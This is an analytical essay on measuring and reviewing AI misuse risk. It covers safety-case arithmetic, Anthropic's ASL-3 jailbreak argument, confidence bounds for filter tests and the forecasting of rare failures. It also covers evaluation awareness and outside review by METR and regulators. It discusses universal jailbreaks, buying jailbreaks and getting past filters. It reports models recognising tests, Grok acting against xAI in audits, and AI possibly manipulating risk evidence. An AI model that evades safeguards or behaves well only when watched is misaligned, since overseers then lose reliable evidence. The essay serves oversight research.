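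A simplified version of the invented case shows what this implies. Suppose that there are two attempts a year, that an attack takes 100 days with the unguarded model, that half of the attackers persist that long, and that 1 percent of those succeed. If success without AI is negligible, the yearly risk is

2 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 1 in 100.

If the red team finds that safeguards add 100 days, the remaining risk depends on how many attackers would continue for 200:

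| Attackers who persist for 200 days | Yearly risk | Reduction factor |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 1 in 500 | 5 |
| 2 percent | 1 in 2,500 | 25 |
| 0.5 percent | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |

The same red-team result could therefore support a factor of 5 or a factor of 100. No test of the filter can settle which is right, because the answer depends on how patient terrorists are. In the safety case, only some of the inputs come from measurement:

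| Input | Source |
|---|---|
| Time needed to get past the filters | Measured by the red team |
| Time lost to account bans | Measured, with expert judgement about illegal ways to get accounts |
| Chance of success with the unguarded model | Expert judgement, informed by capability tests |
| Chance of success without AI | Expert judgement |
| Number of attempts, attackers' persistence and harm per success | Expert judgement |
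| Whether the test requests are representative | Expert judgement |
| The limit, T | Chosen by the company |

Clymer and colleagues try to make the judgements err on the side of caution. Their red team is more skilled than a typical novice, has at least the same resources, and may answer the easiest requests first. Its members own no shares in the company, so they don't profit if the AI model passes. But some of the risk model's assumptions could understate the risk. It assumes a fixed number of attempts a year, but a capable AI model might encourage more people to try, as in the earlier example where it doubled the number of groups.

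Under the safety case, the company also continues testing after release. If it predicts that the risk will exceed T, it has one month to strengthen its safeguards or restrict access. Clymer and colleagues call the month arbitrary, but they test it with a simulation in which a universal jailbreak suddenly makes the safeguards useless. With their example figures, the risk takes three months to exceed T because attackers need time to finish their projects. This argument would fail for an attack that needs only a few days of help.

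They describe the whole calculation as a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters" but think it is generally better than no model. This seems right, provided the company publishes the range of results and not just one factor. Critics could then look for evidence about persistence, such as how long past plotters kept going after setbacks.

### Anthropic's ASL-3 argument

Anthropic faced the same problem with a real model in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), its name for a stricter set of protections. Its policy required safeguards that made the company "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the model. Anthropic decided against a numerical target because it could not base an estimate of the risk on solid real-world statistics. Instead, it took the requirement to mean that it should identify the most likely ways AI could help someone build and use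 a weapon, and put significant obstacles in the way. It acknowledged that others might read the standard more strictly.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* leaves a similar amount to judgement. OpenAI does not deploy a model with dangerous capabilities until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks, and an internal group of company leaders recommends which safeguards are sufficient.

Anthropic thought the greatest danger was a universal jailbreak that anyone could find on the internet. It argued that such jailbreaks were hard to discover, that it would notice them through its bug bounty and contractors who watch forums and black markets, and that it could often fix them in 1 to 10 days. It concluded that effective public jailbreaks would be "available for 1 day out of 5–10, or less".

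This is the only figure in the argument that resembles a level of risk, and Anthropic did not show how it reached it. The share of days depends on two quantities:

share of days = days each jailbreak stays usable ÷ days between new ones.

If each jailbreak stayed usable for five days, a new one would have to appear every 50 days for jailbreaks to be usable a tenth of the time. Anthropic gave typical repair times but no estimate of how often new jailbreaks would appear. It could check the forecast later by recording when each jailbreak became public and when it stopped working, which makes the forecast easier to test than most claims about catastrophic risk.

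Even if the forecast is correct, risk may not fall by a factor of 5 to 10. An attacker who needed help on 30 separate days, and could get it only when a jailbreak was available, would have to stretch the project over 150 to 300 days, and some attackers would give up. But an attacker who could get all the necessary answers in one day would only have to wait for a day when a jailbreak was available. Based on consultations with experts, Anthropic assumed that attackers need dozens of answers over weeks or months, but it admitted that it was uncertain.

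Anthropic also expected jailbreaks to make the model less useful, and tested this by having 24 novices, in three groups of eight, write plans for acquiring a virus. One group had only the internet, another had an unguarded model, and the third had a guarded model with a tool that applied a known jailbreak. The jailbreak group did no better than the internet group, even though it had an extra day because of technical problems. The group with the unguarded model did significantly better than both. This is useful evidence about that jailbreak, but a trial this small could have missed a moderate benefit. Anthropic warned against applying the result to other jailbreaks.

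Applying the 50-hour average for expert time also required a judgement, because it came from the public challenge, which used a different filter from the one protecting Claude Opus 4. Anthropic wanted the deployed filter to refuse fewer harmless requests and used a smaller classifier, and it acknowledged that these changes might make the filter easier to beat.

Anthropic considered six other routes, including finding a private jailbreak, buying one, abusing a trusted customer's access, and stealing the model. It called each one unlikely but gave no probabilities. If each route independently gave an attacker a 1 percent chance of full access, the combined chance would be about 6 percent, and the safeguards could reduce risk by at most a factor of 17.

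A novice may also be able to afford to buy a jailbreak. Anthropic paid up to $26,000 for one, and Clymer and colleagues assume that a novice has at most almost $30,000, enough to offer slightly more. They suggest that developers buy jailbreaks from black markets themselves when a novice could afford them. Anthropic relies partly on the added risk of detection that a buyer would face.

Anthropic's argument supports the modest conclusion that the filters made misuse much harder than it was when universal jailbreaks were easy to find. It doesn't support the claim that they reduced risk by a factor of 100, and Anthropic didn't make that claim.

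### Attackers who adapt

A block rate measures performance only against attacks that people had thought of by the date of the test. The effort an attack takes can also fall sharply after the first success. An expert may need 50 hours to find a jailbreak, but anyone who reads about it may need only minutes to use it. Automated red-teaming systems like Anthropic's could reduce the effort further.

Anthropic keeps testing its safeguards and tries to repair weaknesses quickly. When it learns of a jailbreak, it has a language model write many variations and trains the filter on them. To test this approach, it divided about 16,000 prompts from earlier red-teaming by date. Training on variations of the earlier attacks cut the success rate of the later ones from 11 percent to 0.53 percent, a factor of about 20. Building the new filter took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took another hour or two,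 although releasing it could take days.

The result shows that a repair can stop attacks that are new to the filter. But the later attacks were aimed at the old filter, not the repaired one, so the test doesn't show how quickly attackers would have found a new weakness. Anthropic acknowledges that repairs work less well against attacks that differ from the known ones. Repairs can also make the filter wrongly flag more harmless requests. On one set of advanced biology questions, the share of harmless requests flagged rose from 17.9 to 21.5 percent.

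Defenders have some advantages in practice that they lack in a test. Anthropic left its filter unchanged during the public challenge in 2025, but it could repair a filter in use. Participants could also use an automatic grader to check whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker would have to try the instructions in a laboratory.

Fixing a jailbreak can't undo what an attacker has already learned from using it. If a jailbreak keeps working for ten days, the developer must either notice it sooner or rely on attackers needing more time than that. A developer that claims to have reduced risk by a factor of 100 therefore has to keep measuring how long jailbreaks keep working, as well as how many attacks its current filter blocks. Anthropic promised in 2025 to reassess its whole argument at least once a year and to take corrective action within 30 days of learning about an important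 change. The yearly review would be too slow on its own, since a new jailbreak can make the previous test results obsolete in a day.

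## How much testing a numerical target requires

A safeguard test covers only a sample of the requests the safeguard will face, so a poor safeguard can pass by luck. A developer that claims a failure rate below some limit therefore has to show that luck is an unlikely explanation for the test result.

### Counting failures

Suppose that a filter fails on a share p of requests. In n independent tests on randomly chosen requests, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper confidence bound is the value of p at which such a clean result would have only a 5 percent chance:

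(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. Any filter with a failure rate above this bound would have less than a 5 percent chance of showing no failures in the test.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean tests for 95 percent confidence | Clean tests for 99 percent confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 59 | 90 |
| 1 in 200 | 598 | 919 |
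| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 |

So 59 questions could have been enough to check xAI's former limit of 1 in 20, if the model answered none of them.

When some tests fail, the upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which there would be a 5 percent chance of k or fewer failures in n tests. A filter that fails 3 tests in 100 has a measured failure rate of 3 percent, but the bound is about 7.6 percent. A filter with a true failure rate of 5 percent would fail three or fewer of 100 tests about a quarter of the time, so the result doesn't establish a rate below 5 percent. Establishing that with three failures takes 153 tests.

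A larger test also makes a good filter less likely to fail by chance. If a filter's true failure rate is 1 percent, well within the limit, it still has a 45 percent chance of failing at least once in 59 tests and being judged to miss the limit. If the developer runs 153 tests and allows up to three failures, that chance falls to 7 percent.

Companies often publish too little for readers to calculate a bound. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports that the model answered harmful requests at a rate of 0.00 across "several thousand" prompts. Any rate below 0.5 percent rounds to 0.00. If there were 3,000 prompts, the model could have answered none, which gives a bound of 1 in 1,000, or as many as 14, which gives a bound of about 1 in 140.

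Sometimes a result is far enough below the limit that sampling error doesn't affect whether the model meets it. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) reports a dishonesty rate of 43 percent on the 1,000 questions of the MASK test. Allowing for sampling error, the upper bound is about 46 percent, which is still below xAI's limit of 50 percent.

### Errors by the grader

With thousands of answers to check, companies usually have another language model decide which are harmful. xAI did this for both Grok models and reported no error rate for the grader. If a grader catches a share s of harmful answers and wrongly flags a share f of harmless ones, then

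flagged rate = s × p + f × (1 − p), so p = (flagged rate − f) ÷ (s − f).

Suppose the grader catches 60 percent of harmful answers, wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless ones, and flags 4 percent of all answers. The true rate is then

(0.04 − 0.01) ÷ (0.60 − 0.01) = 5.1 percent.

A model that seemed to meet a 5 percent limit has missed it, and sampling error means it could have missed by more. If 4 percent of 1,000 answers were flagged, the upper bound on the flagged rate is 5.2 percent, and the corrected upper bound is 7.1 percent.

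The accuracy of the correction depends on the estimates of s and f. If experts had labelled 30 answers as harmful and the grader caught 18 of them, its catch rate could be anywhere from about 41 to 77 percent. The corrected rate could then be anywhere from 3.9 to 7.6 percent, even before allowing for sampling error in the 4 percent.

For very low limits, false alarms become the main problem. This grader would flag about 300 answers from a perfect model tested on 30,000 prompts. Experts can review all 300 and discard the mistakes, but they can't review the tens of thousands of unflagged answers for harm the grader missed. A developer can allow for those misses by running more tests. With a grader that catches 60 percent of harmful answers, ruling out a rate of 1 in 20 takes 99 tests with no flags, instead of the 59 needed with a grader that catches every harmful answer.

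### Why testing alone can't show that a catastrophe is rare

Software engineers found decades ago, when computers began to fly aircraft, that some targets require too much testing to be practical. To show with 95 percent confidence that a system fails less than once in a billion hours, they would have to run it for three billion hours without a failure. That would take about 340,000 years with one copy of the system, or about 34 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

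Butler and Finelli worked through a similar example at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. One copy of a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure.

One possible shortcut in testing is to fix each fault as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In one experiment, a program's failure rate fell from 98 percent of inputs after the first repair to 0.08 percent after the sixth. If that trend had continued, engineers would have needed to remove 23 faults to reach the required rate, and finding the last one alone would have taken about 340,000 years.

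The other shortcut is to combine several programs written by different teams and multiply their failure rates. This works only if the programs fail independently. Butler and Finelli describe programs that would fail together about once in ten billion hours if they were independent, but actually do so once in ten million hours. Engineers could test them for 100 years and would probably never see a joint failure. In a real experiment with 27 versions of a program and a million inputs, joint failures were far more common than they would have been if the versions had failed independently. An AI developer that multiplies the failure rates of its filters is also assuming that they fail independently.

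Littlewood and Strigini made a similar case in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). Looking back in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they found that cheap computing had made much longer simulated tests feasible, but more of the doubt was now about whether the simulation was realistic and whether the program that judged the results was correct. They also denied having set a universal limit on what testing can show. How low a failure rate engineers can demonstrate depends on the system and the evidence they can collect.

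Testing an AI filter is much easier than testing a flight computer, because a company can run 30,000 prompts in parallel. That is enough to check a limit of 1 in 10,000 on harmful answers. The same method would require about 30,000 years without an attack to check a limit of 1 in 10,000 on the yearly chance of one.

Engineers disagree about what to do in this situation. According to Littlewood and Strigini, some colleagues think that assigning failure probabilities to design faults tempts engineers to delude themselves, and would rely on better engineering practices instead. Littlewood and Strigini reply that nobody can compare those practices without asking how often the resulting systems fail. They also see a benefit in using probability because it sometimes shows how little confidence anyone should have in a system before it enters service.

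### Forecasting rare behaviour from a small test

Popular language models receive billions of requests a day, so a failure too rare to appear in a test may happen often in use. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict such failures from the most extreme results in a test set.

Their method relies on the fact that a model's answers vary. A request that the model refuses 9,999 times in 10,000 looks safe if testers try it once. Jones and colleagues instead estimate each request's elicitation probability, the chance that a single answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. They then:

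1. convert each probability p to a score, −ln(−ln p);
2. take the ten highest scores in the test set;
3. fit a straight line between these scores and the logarithm of how rare they are;
4. extend the line to the number of requests expected in use.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. It implies that if p is written as 10⁻ᵏ, each tenfold increase in the number of requests shrinks k by the same factor. In this invented example, k falls by a third each time:

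| Number of requests | k | Chance of harm from the riskiest request | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Test |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 | Test |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | 1 in 60 | Forecast |

To check the method, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 requests for instructions on making each of 19 dangerous substances. They used sets of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast how risky the riskiest request would be in separate sets of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of 10 of the true value 72 percent of the time. It was too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the results.

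The average error was much larger, at 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the 28 percent that were off by more than a factor of 10 must have been off by a factor of at least about 3,000 on average. A developer that allowed for the average error would need a forecast of 1 in 500,000 to claim a rate below 1 in 10,000, and some forecasts would still be off by more than the average.

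Most of these results concern the probability that the model writes one particular harmful sentence. Researchers can calculate this probability without sampling any answers. In a smaller and more realistic test, Jones and colleagues sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for a keyword that indicated useful instructions. The average error was only a factor of about 1.5.

The method also worked for some behaviour that users hadn't requested, such as choosing to gain power in multiple-choice scenarios. But Jones and colleagues extrapolated by at most a factor of 1,000, gave no margins of error for individual forecasts, and drew the test requests and the later requests from the same source. They did not test the method against attackers who adapt.

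### Later methods for rare failures

Measuring elicitation probabilities by brute force is expensive. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduced the cost with importance sampling. They altered the model's internal activity to make it more willing to give harmful answers, sampled from the altered version, and gave each harmful answer a weight:

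weight = probability under the original model ÷ probability under the altered model.

If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely as the original to write a particular failing answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of a failure. This method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling and could estimate a probability of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. Five hundred ordinary samples would have only a 5 percent chance of including even one such failure.

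Angell and colleagues also showed that checking only one answer per request can miss most of the requests that a model sometimes answers harmfully. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that anyone can download, gave harmful answers to 1.6 percent of 313 requests when the researchers took its single most likely answer to each. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 percent of them. The wording of a request also mattered greatly. Another small model, Phi-4, had about a 1 in a million chance of answering a question on spreading xenophobia, but a 19 percent chance of answering an ordinary rewording of it.

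Importance sampling requires access to the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on most commercial models. It also depends on a grader that may make mistakes. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) instead describes training AI agents so that Jones and colleagues' forecasts of the agents' worst behaviour become more accurate. The paper warns that methods such as importance sampling deliberately cause many failures during testing, which could be dangerous if the failures are severe. Agents trained to be predictable aren't necessarily safe, because disasters can be frequent and still be forecast accurately.

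Small samples can also produce convincing but false patterns in extreme results. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, measured how quickly very toxic answers become rarer as toxicity rises, with and without a disturbance to the model. With 2,000 prompts, the disturbance seemed to have a large effect, and the fitted curve passed a standard check. With 30,000 prompts, the effect was about 30 times smaller. Zhou used a different method from Jones and colleagues, so this doesn't refute their results. But Jones and colleagues based their forecasts on only ten extreme answers, fewer than the 100 behind Zhou's misleading curve.

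### When the sample doesn't represent real use

These calculations apply only to requests like those in the test. xAI reported that Grok 4.20 answered almost no harmful requests in ordinary chat, but its violation rate was 30 percent on AgentHarm, a test of whether models will carry out malicious tasks with software tools. A customer who uses the model as an agent would learn little from the chat figure.

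Tests are also less informative when they resemble one another. Suppose that a developer writes 300 questions and rewords each 100 times, for 30,000 prompts. If results for rewordings of the same question have a correlation of 0.1, the effective number of independent tests is

30,000 ÷ (1 + 99 × 0.1) ≈ 2,750.

A clean result would then rule out a failure rate of about 1 in 900 instead of 1 in 10,000.

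The assumption that requests are random fails when someone is attacking the model. Suppose that 1 in 100,000 prompts is a working jailbreak. A developer that draws 30,000 prompts at random has only a 26 percent chance of finding at least one, but an attacker who finds one can use it in every request. Red-teaming looks for such prompts directly, but *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) points out that a search for failures can't measure how probable those failures are among ordinary requests. A developer needs both random sampling and red-teaming, and shouldn't report the result of one as if it came from the other.

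### Testing until the model passes

A developer can also get a good result by repeating a set of tests. A filter with a true failure rate of 5 percent has about a 5 percent chance of passing all 59 tests in a set. If the developer runs the set ten times with fresh prompts and reports only the best run, the chance of a pass rises to 39 percent. Stopping a single run as soon as the measured failure rate falls below the limit also makes a pass more likely.

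Retesting is reasonable after a repair, but the developer has to account for the extra chances to pass by luck. If it plans up to ten runs and wants no more than a 5 percent chance of a false pass overall, it can allow 0.5 percent for each. Every run then needs 104 clean tests instead of 59. Each run also needs new prompts, since a filter trained on the old ones may have learned to block only those.

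### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It matters most for tests of a model's own conduct, where a model with a harmful goal has a reason to hide that goal. In tests of how a model responds to attackers' requests, evaluation awareness could make the model refuse more often, or answer because it thinks the request is only an exercise.

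xAI measured how often its models mentioned being in a test during automated audits, which put them in scenarios designed to tempt them into misconduct. The rates were 10 percent for Grok 4, 8 percent for Grok 4.1 and 9 percent for Grok 4.20. xAI acknowledges that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, so these are minimum figures.

Suppose that a model always behaves well when it recognises a test, and otherwise behaves as it would in real use. If it recognises a share a of the tests, then

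real rate = measured rate ÷ (1 − a).

In the same audits, Grok 4.20 acted against xAI in 4 percent of the relevant scenarios. If it recognised 9 percent of those scenarios as tests and never acted against xAI in them, the real rate would be 4.4 percent, but if it silently recognised 80 percent, the real rate would be 20 percent.

For the same reason, passing every test is weaker evidence if the model can tell when it is being tested. If a model recognised 90 percent of 30,000 tests, only the other 3,000 would provide evidence about its behaviour in use, enough to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000. If it recognised all of them, even a billion passed tests would provide no such evidence. More realistic tests help, and xAI revised its audit scenarios for this reason, but a developer can't confirm that they worked just because the model doesn't mention being tested.

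### A target that can be tested

A developer can avoid many of these problems by deciding the details of the test before running it. The invented specification below is for a target of giving harmful answers to fewer than 1 in 200 requests for help growing a dangerous pathogen.

| Item | Specification |
|---|---|
| Population | Requests in chat and agent use, from a pool that outside biologists have written and the developer has not used for training |
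| Sample | 1,940 requests drawn at random, each based on a different question, with one answer per request |
| Grader | Catches at least 87 of 100 answers that experts have labelled harmful; experts review every answer it flags |
| Pass mark | No more than three confirmed failures |
| Confidence | 95 percent for the failure rate and 95 percent for the grader's catch rate, so at least 90 percent overall |
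| Stopping rule | One complete run; the developer publishes the result of every run, including any retest on new requests after a repair |

If a grader catches 87 of 100 failures, its catch rate is above 80 percent with 95 percent confidence. Because the grader could still miss up to 20 percent of failures, the test has to show that confirmed failures occur in fewer than 0.4 percent of answers, which is 80 percent of the 0.5 percent limit. If three confirmed failures are allowed, the test needs about 1,940 requests. A model with a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would pass about 93 percent of the time.

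The result applies only to the version of the model and filters that the developer tested. It also doesn't cover attackers who search for weak points. The developer could set a separate target for these attackers, such as 2,000 hours of expert red-teaming without a universal jailbreak, and specify the experts' skills, tools and pay in advance.

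## Who checks the numbers and what they can see

A developer can specify a test carefully and still run it badly or report its results selectively. The table lists the people who might notice, starting with those closest to the developer.

| Checker | What they can see | Whether they can stop a release |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's executives and staff | Everything | Yes, if the executives agree |
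| The board | The full risk assessment and staff comments on it | Yes, but it may hear of the decision only afterwards |
| Invited outside reviewers | The assessment and whatever else the company shares | No |
| Raters | Published documents | No |
| Auditors required by law | Whatever the law entitles them to see | Only if the law attaches that consequence to a failed audit |
| Regulators | In California, published frameworks and regular reports; in the EU, internal documents and the model itself | In California, no; in the EU, yes |

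The more independent a checker is from the company, the less access it usually has. An employee can rerun a test, an invited reviewer can read unpublished results, and a rater can read only what the company publishes. A regulator is the exception if it can demand documents and test the model.

### How Anthropic reviews its own risk reports

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets out four internal steps for each risk report:

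1. Experts at the company assess the risks and draft the report.
2. Colleagues look for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence. The company usually also asks outsiders it trusts for comments.
3. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead.
4. They send their decision, the report and the internal comments to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

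The board and the trust therefore usually learn of a decision after the executives have made it. Their approval is required only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that competitors' models already pose. In the invented case, a report that put the remaining risk at 1 in 10,000 wouldn't need their approval, even if the calculation was poor. They would have to approve a report that put the risk at 1 in 100 and based its case on rivals' models being just as dangerous. The board should examine the second report, but a wrongly low estimate could do as much harm and gets less scrutiny.

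Employees can report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously, without going through the officer who runs it. The board receives a quarterly summary of these reports. Anthropic also promises that non-disparagement agreements won't stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns publicly. An employee who reads the unredacted report might notice that the evidence doesn't support a figure, but can't delay a release.

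Anthropic's August 2026 risk report includes Claude's review of the misalignment assessment. Claude may find errors in the reasoning, but it is hardly independent. Anthropic warns in its policy that once AI systems do much of the research behind a risk assessment, they might manipulate the evidence.

About once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside review of whether it followed the policy's main procedures. The policy limits this review to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Suppose a report put the remaining risk at 1 in 10,000 when the evidence supported an estimate of 1 in 500. Anthropic could still pass the review if it had published the report on time and sent it to the right people.

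### When Anthropic must invite outside reviewers

Anthropic must obtain a full external review of a risk report only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version omits information readers would need to meaningfully judge the report's conclusions. A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the threshold for automating AI research. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request a review of any report.

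GovAI considered these conditions narrow. Anthropic explains them by saying that no well-established organisations or procedures exist for such reviews. GovAI replied that committing to work with reviewers would encourage people to set up these organisations. The conditions may matter less now that Anthropic has met the research threshold. Whether its next report needs a review should depend mainly on how much of the report Anthropic redacts.

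In a full review, reviewers receive the report within a week of the board receiving it and have 30 days to comment publicly. Anthropic withholds only what it must to comply with the law or protect its legal rights. Reviewers assess the evidence and the reasoning, explain any disagreements, and judge whether the public redactions are reasonable. They must keep confidential information secret but can otherwise publish any criticism. Anthropic chooses the reviewers with the trust's approval and excludes anyone with a financial interest in the company or close personal ties to its staff.

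A reviewer who finds a serious error can't stop a release. Executives may already have approved the report, and the reviewer's comments can arrive 37 days after the board receives it. Anthropic hopes eventually to give directors the comments before they consider the report.

### What METR's reviews found

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk assessments. According to its *Featured Research*, METR accepts no payment for this work, but companies give it access to their models and the tokens to run them. A company could refuse access next time, which gives any reviewer a reason to be lenient.

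The early reviews were mostly favourable. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covered Claude Opus 4.6, METR found the evidence generally clear but wanted more analysis in places. It had reviewed two versions of Anthropic's report, three weeks apart, and expected Anthropic to update the public version to match the later one.

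In May, METR (2026) was much more critical. Anthropic had argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, citing a survey of its staff's use of the model. METR objected that:

- the sample was too small and the answer options too coarse;
- the framing of the survey could have affected the answers, and earlier research had shown that people answer such questions unreliably;
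- AI could speed up research substantially, and so add to the danger, before it automated research fully;
- Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

Of these problems, the small sample matters most, as a hypothetical survey shows. Suppose a company asks 16 employees whether a model could replace a researcher. Fifteen say no and one doesn't answer. The 95 percent upper bound on the share of staff who would say yes is 18 percent. If the company wrongly counts the missing answer as a no, the bound is 17 percent. The miscount barely changes the bound, but with so few answers, nearly a fifth of the staff could still say yes. Still, an error in so few answers raises doubts about how carefully anyone checked the other figures.

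METR said it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the report. It agreed because of what it had learned since the model's release, including the results of its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any important field. Anthropic did not have this evidence when it released the model. Also, if a developer reaches a correct conclusion by a weak method, that gives little reason to trust its next conclusion.

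METR expected Anthropic to revise the report and prepared an updated review to cover the changes. The updated version, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), still found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic's rating in the revised case was still "very low".

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside a company for an extended period, with access to its data and staff. METR has moved towards this arrangement in 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR more direct access to unpublished information, and more editorial independence, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) than for earlier evaluations. METR wants the whole industry to adopt regular assessments of this kind.

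METR then spent 11 weeks investigating how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, an article about AI that improves itself, METR saw internal test scores and data on how Anthropic trains its models, and interviewed the people who build them. METR estimated that about 80 percent of the recent speed-up in progress came from Anthropic's use of its own AI.

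This investigation shows how much an outsider can miss. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi writes that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that progress had jumped once but otherwise continued at the old pace. The unreleased models made that explanation implausible. Including them also raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7, the figure in one of Anthropic's documents, to about 1.9.

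Anthropic redacted most of METR's reasoning for the 80 percent figure, including most of the evidence METR found most convincing. METR acknowledged that readers would have to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. In its separate review of the August risk report, METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. Such disclosures tell readers that evidence is missing, but readers still can't check the figure themselves.

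Anthropic changed its position on the threshold for automated research. SiliconANGLE reported that in August the company said progress had not doubled, but that it was less confident of this than before. METR published its findings on November 5, and one of its researchers, Ajeya Cotra, wrote that the threshold seemed to have been crossed already. Five days later, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. The timing suggests that METR's work had some influence, but Anthropic also relied on its own forecast, so outsiders can't tell how much METR's work mattered.

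The review was also slow compared with the pace of development. It covered Anthropic's models as of July 15 and appeared 113 days later. By then, according to dates in The Indian Express, Anthropic had finished training two more internal models. A review on this schedule can correct a company's methods, but it comes too late to inform the decision to use the models it covers.

### Ratings based on public documents

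Raters can grade a company's safety framework without its permission. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues graded 12 companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each criterion from 0 percent (no mention) to 100 percent (the highest possible standard). One researcher gave the first scores for three of the four dimensions the criteria cover, and another did so for the fourth, governance. Two more then checked that the scores were consistent across companies.

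| Dimension | Median | Highest company | Best score on every criterion combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16 percent | OpenAI, 32 | 47 percent |
| Analysing risks and setting limits | 17 percent | OpenAI, 28 | 28 percent |
| Reducing risks | 21 percent | Anthropic, 41 | 54 percent |
| Governance | 20 percent | Anthropic, 49 | 75 percent |
| Overall | 18 percent | Anthropic, 34 | 51 percent |

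The last column shows what a company would score if it copied the best existing commitment on every criterion. It would score 75 percent on governance but only 28 percent on risk analysis, which includes numerical limits, because no competitor has a good example to copy. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and none published the probability or severity of the scenarios it had considered. The Future of Life Institute's 2026 index also found that some frameworks lacked numerical thresholds.

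The overall scores are a poor measure of the quality of a company's numbers. Each dimension counts for a quarter of the score, so Anthropic's 34 percent reflects both its 49 percent for governance and its 21 percent for risk analysis. Stelling and colleagues also grade whether a commitment exists, not whether the commitment is a good one, so a company could gain points for stating clearly that it would accept a 1 in 10 chance of a catastrophe each year.

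Other raters can reach very different results. Stelling and colleagues and AI Lab Watch both gave Google DeepMind 20 percent, but Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21 percent, while AI Lab Watch, which considers more than the frameworks, gave it 5. Raters can also have conflicts of interest. Stelling and colleagues worked at SaferAI, which had helped G42, an AI company, write its framework, and G42 came third. They disclosed this and published quotations and reasons for all 780 scores, so readers can check them for bias. Their scores for Anthropic cover version 2.2 of its policy, which the company has since replaced.

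In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer examined five companies' frameworks from 2023 to 2025 and found that none stated an acceptable level of remaining risk or described a process for estimating probabilities. They also objected to wording that treats a model's assessed risk as its actual risk. For example, Google DeepMind promised protections for models that "pose" severe risks, but it could act only on models it had assessed as posing them. A company could make this difference explicit by publishing a probability that its tests had missed a dangerous ability.

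Like SaferAI, Collman and colleagues would welcome the criticism that a published estimate attracts. They suspect that companies avoid such estimates because realistic ones would discourage investors and alarm politicians. That may be true of some companies, but companies would also have good reason for caution if their estimates were uncertain by a factor of 100.

### What the law allows someone to check

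California's Senate Bill 53 holds a company to the framework it wrote itself. Stelling and colleagues report that the state can fine a company up to $1 million per violation, although it is still unclear what counts as a violation. The law's main duties apply to companies with yearly revenue above $500 million, and for a company at that threshold, the largest fine for a single violation would be 0.2 percent of revenue. According to GovAI, the law also requires quarterly reports on catastrophic risk. The law doesn't let the state block a release.

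This approach checks whether a company follows its framework, not whether the number in it is adequate. A company that promised a failure rate below 1 in 200 and measured 1 in 100 would have broken its promise, but one that promised only to keep risk "acceptable" would be much harder to fine for the same result. The law therefore gives companies a reason to avoid numbers. xAI dropped its two numerical limits within six months of the law taking effect, though it didn't explain why, and the law may have had nothing to do with it.

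The European Commission has stronger powers. Since August 2026, it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. The Act lets it demand documents and appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, so those experts could test a claimed failure rate. It can also order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and fine it up to 3 percent of worldwide yearly turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. But under the European code, a company still chooses how much risk to accept, so even an accurate measurement wouldn't show whether the company's limit was too high.

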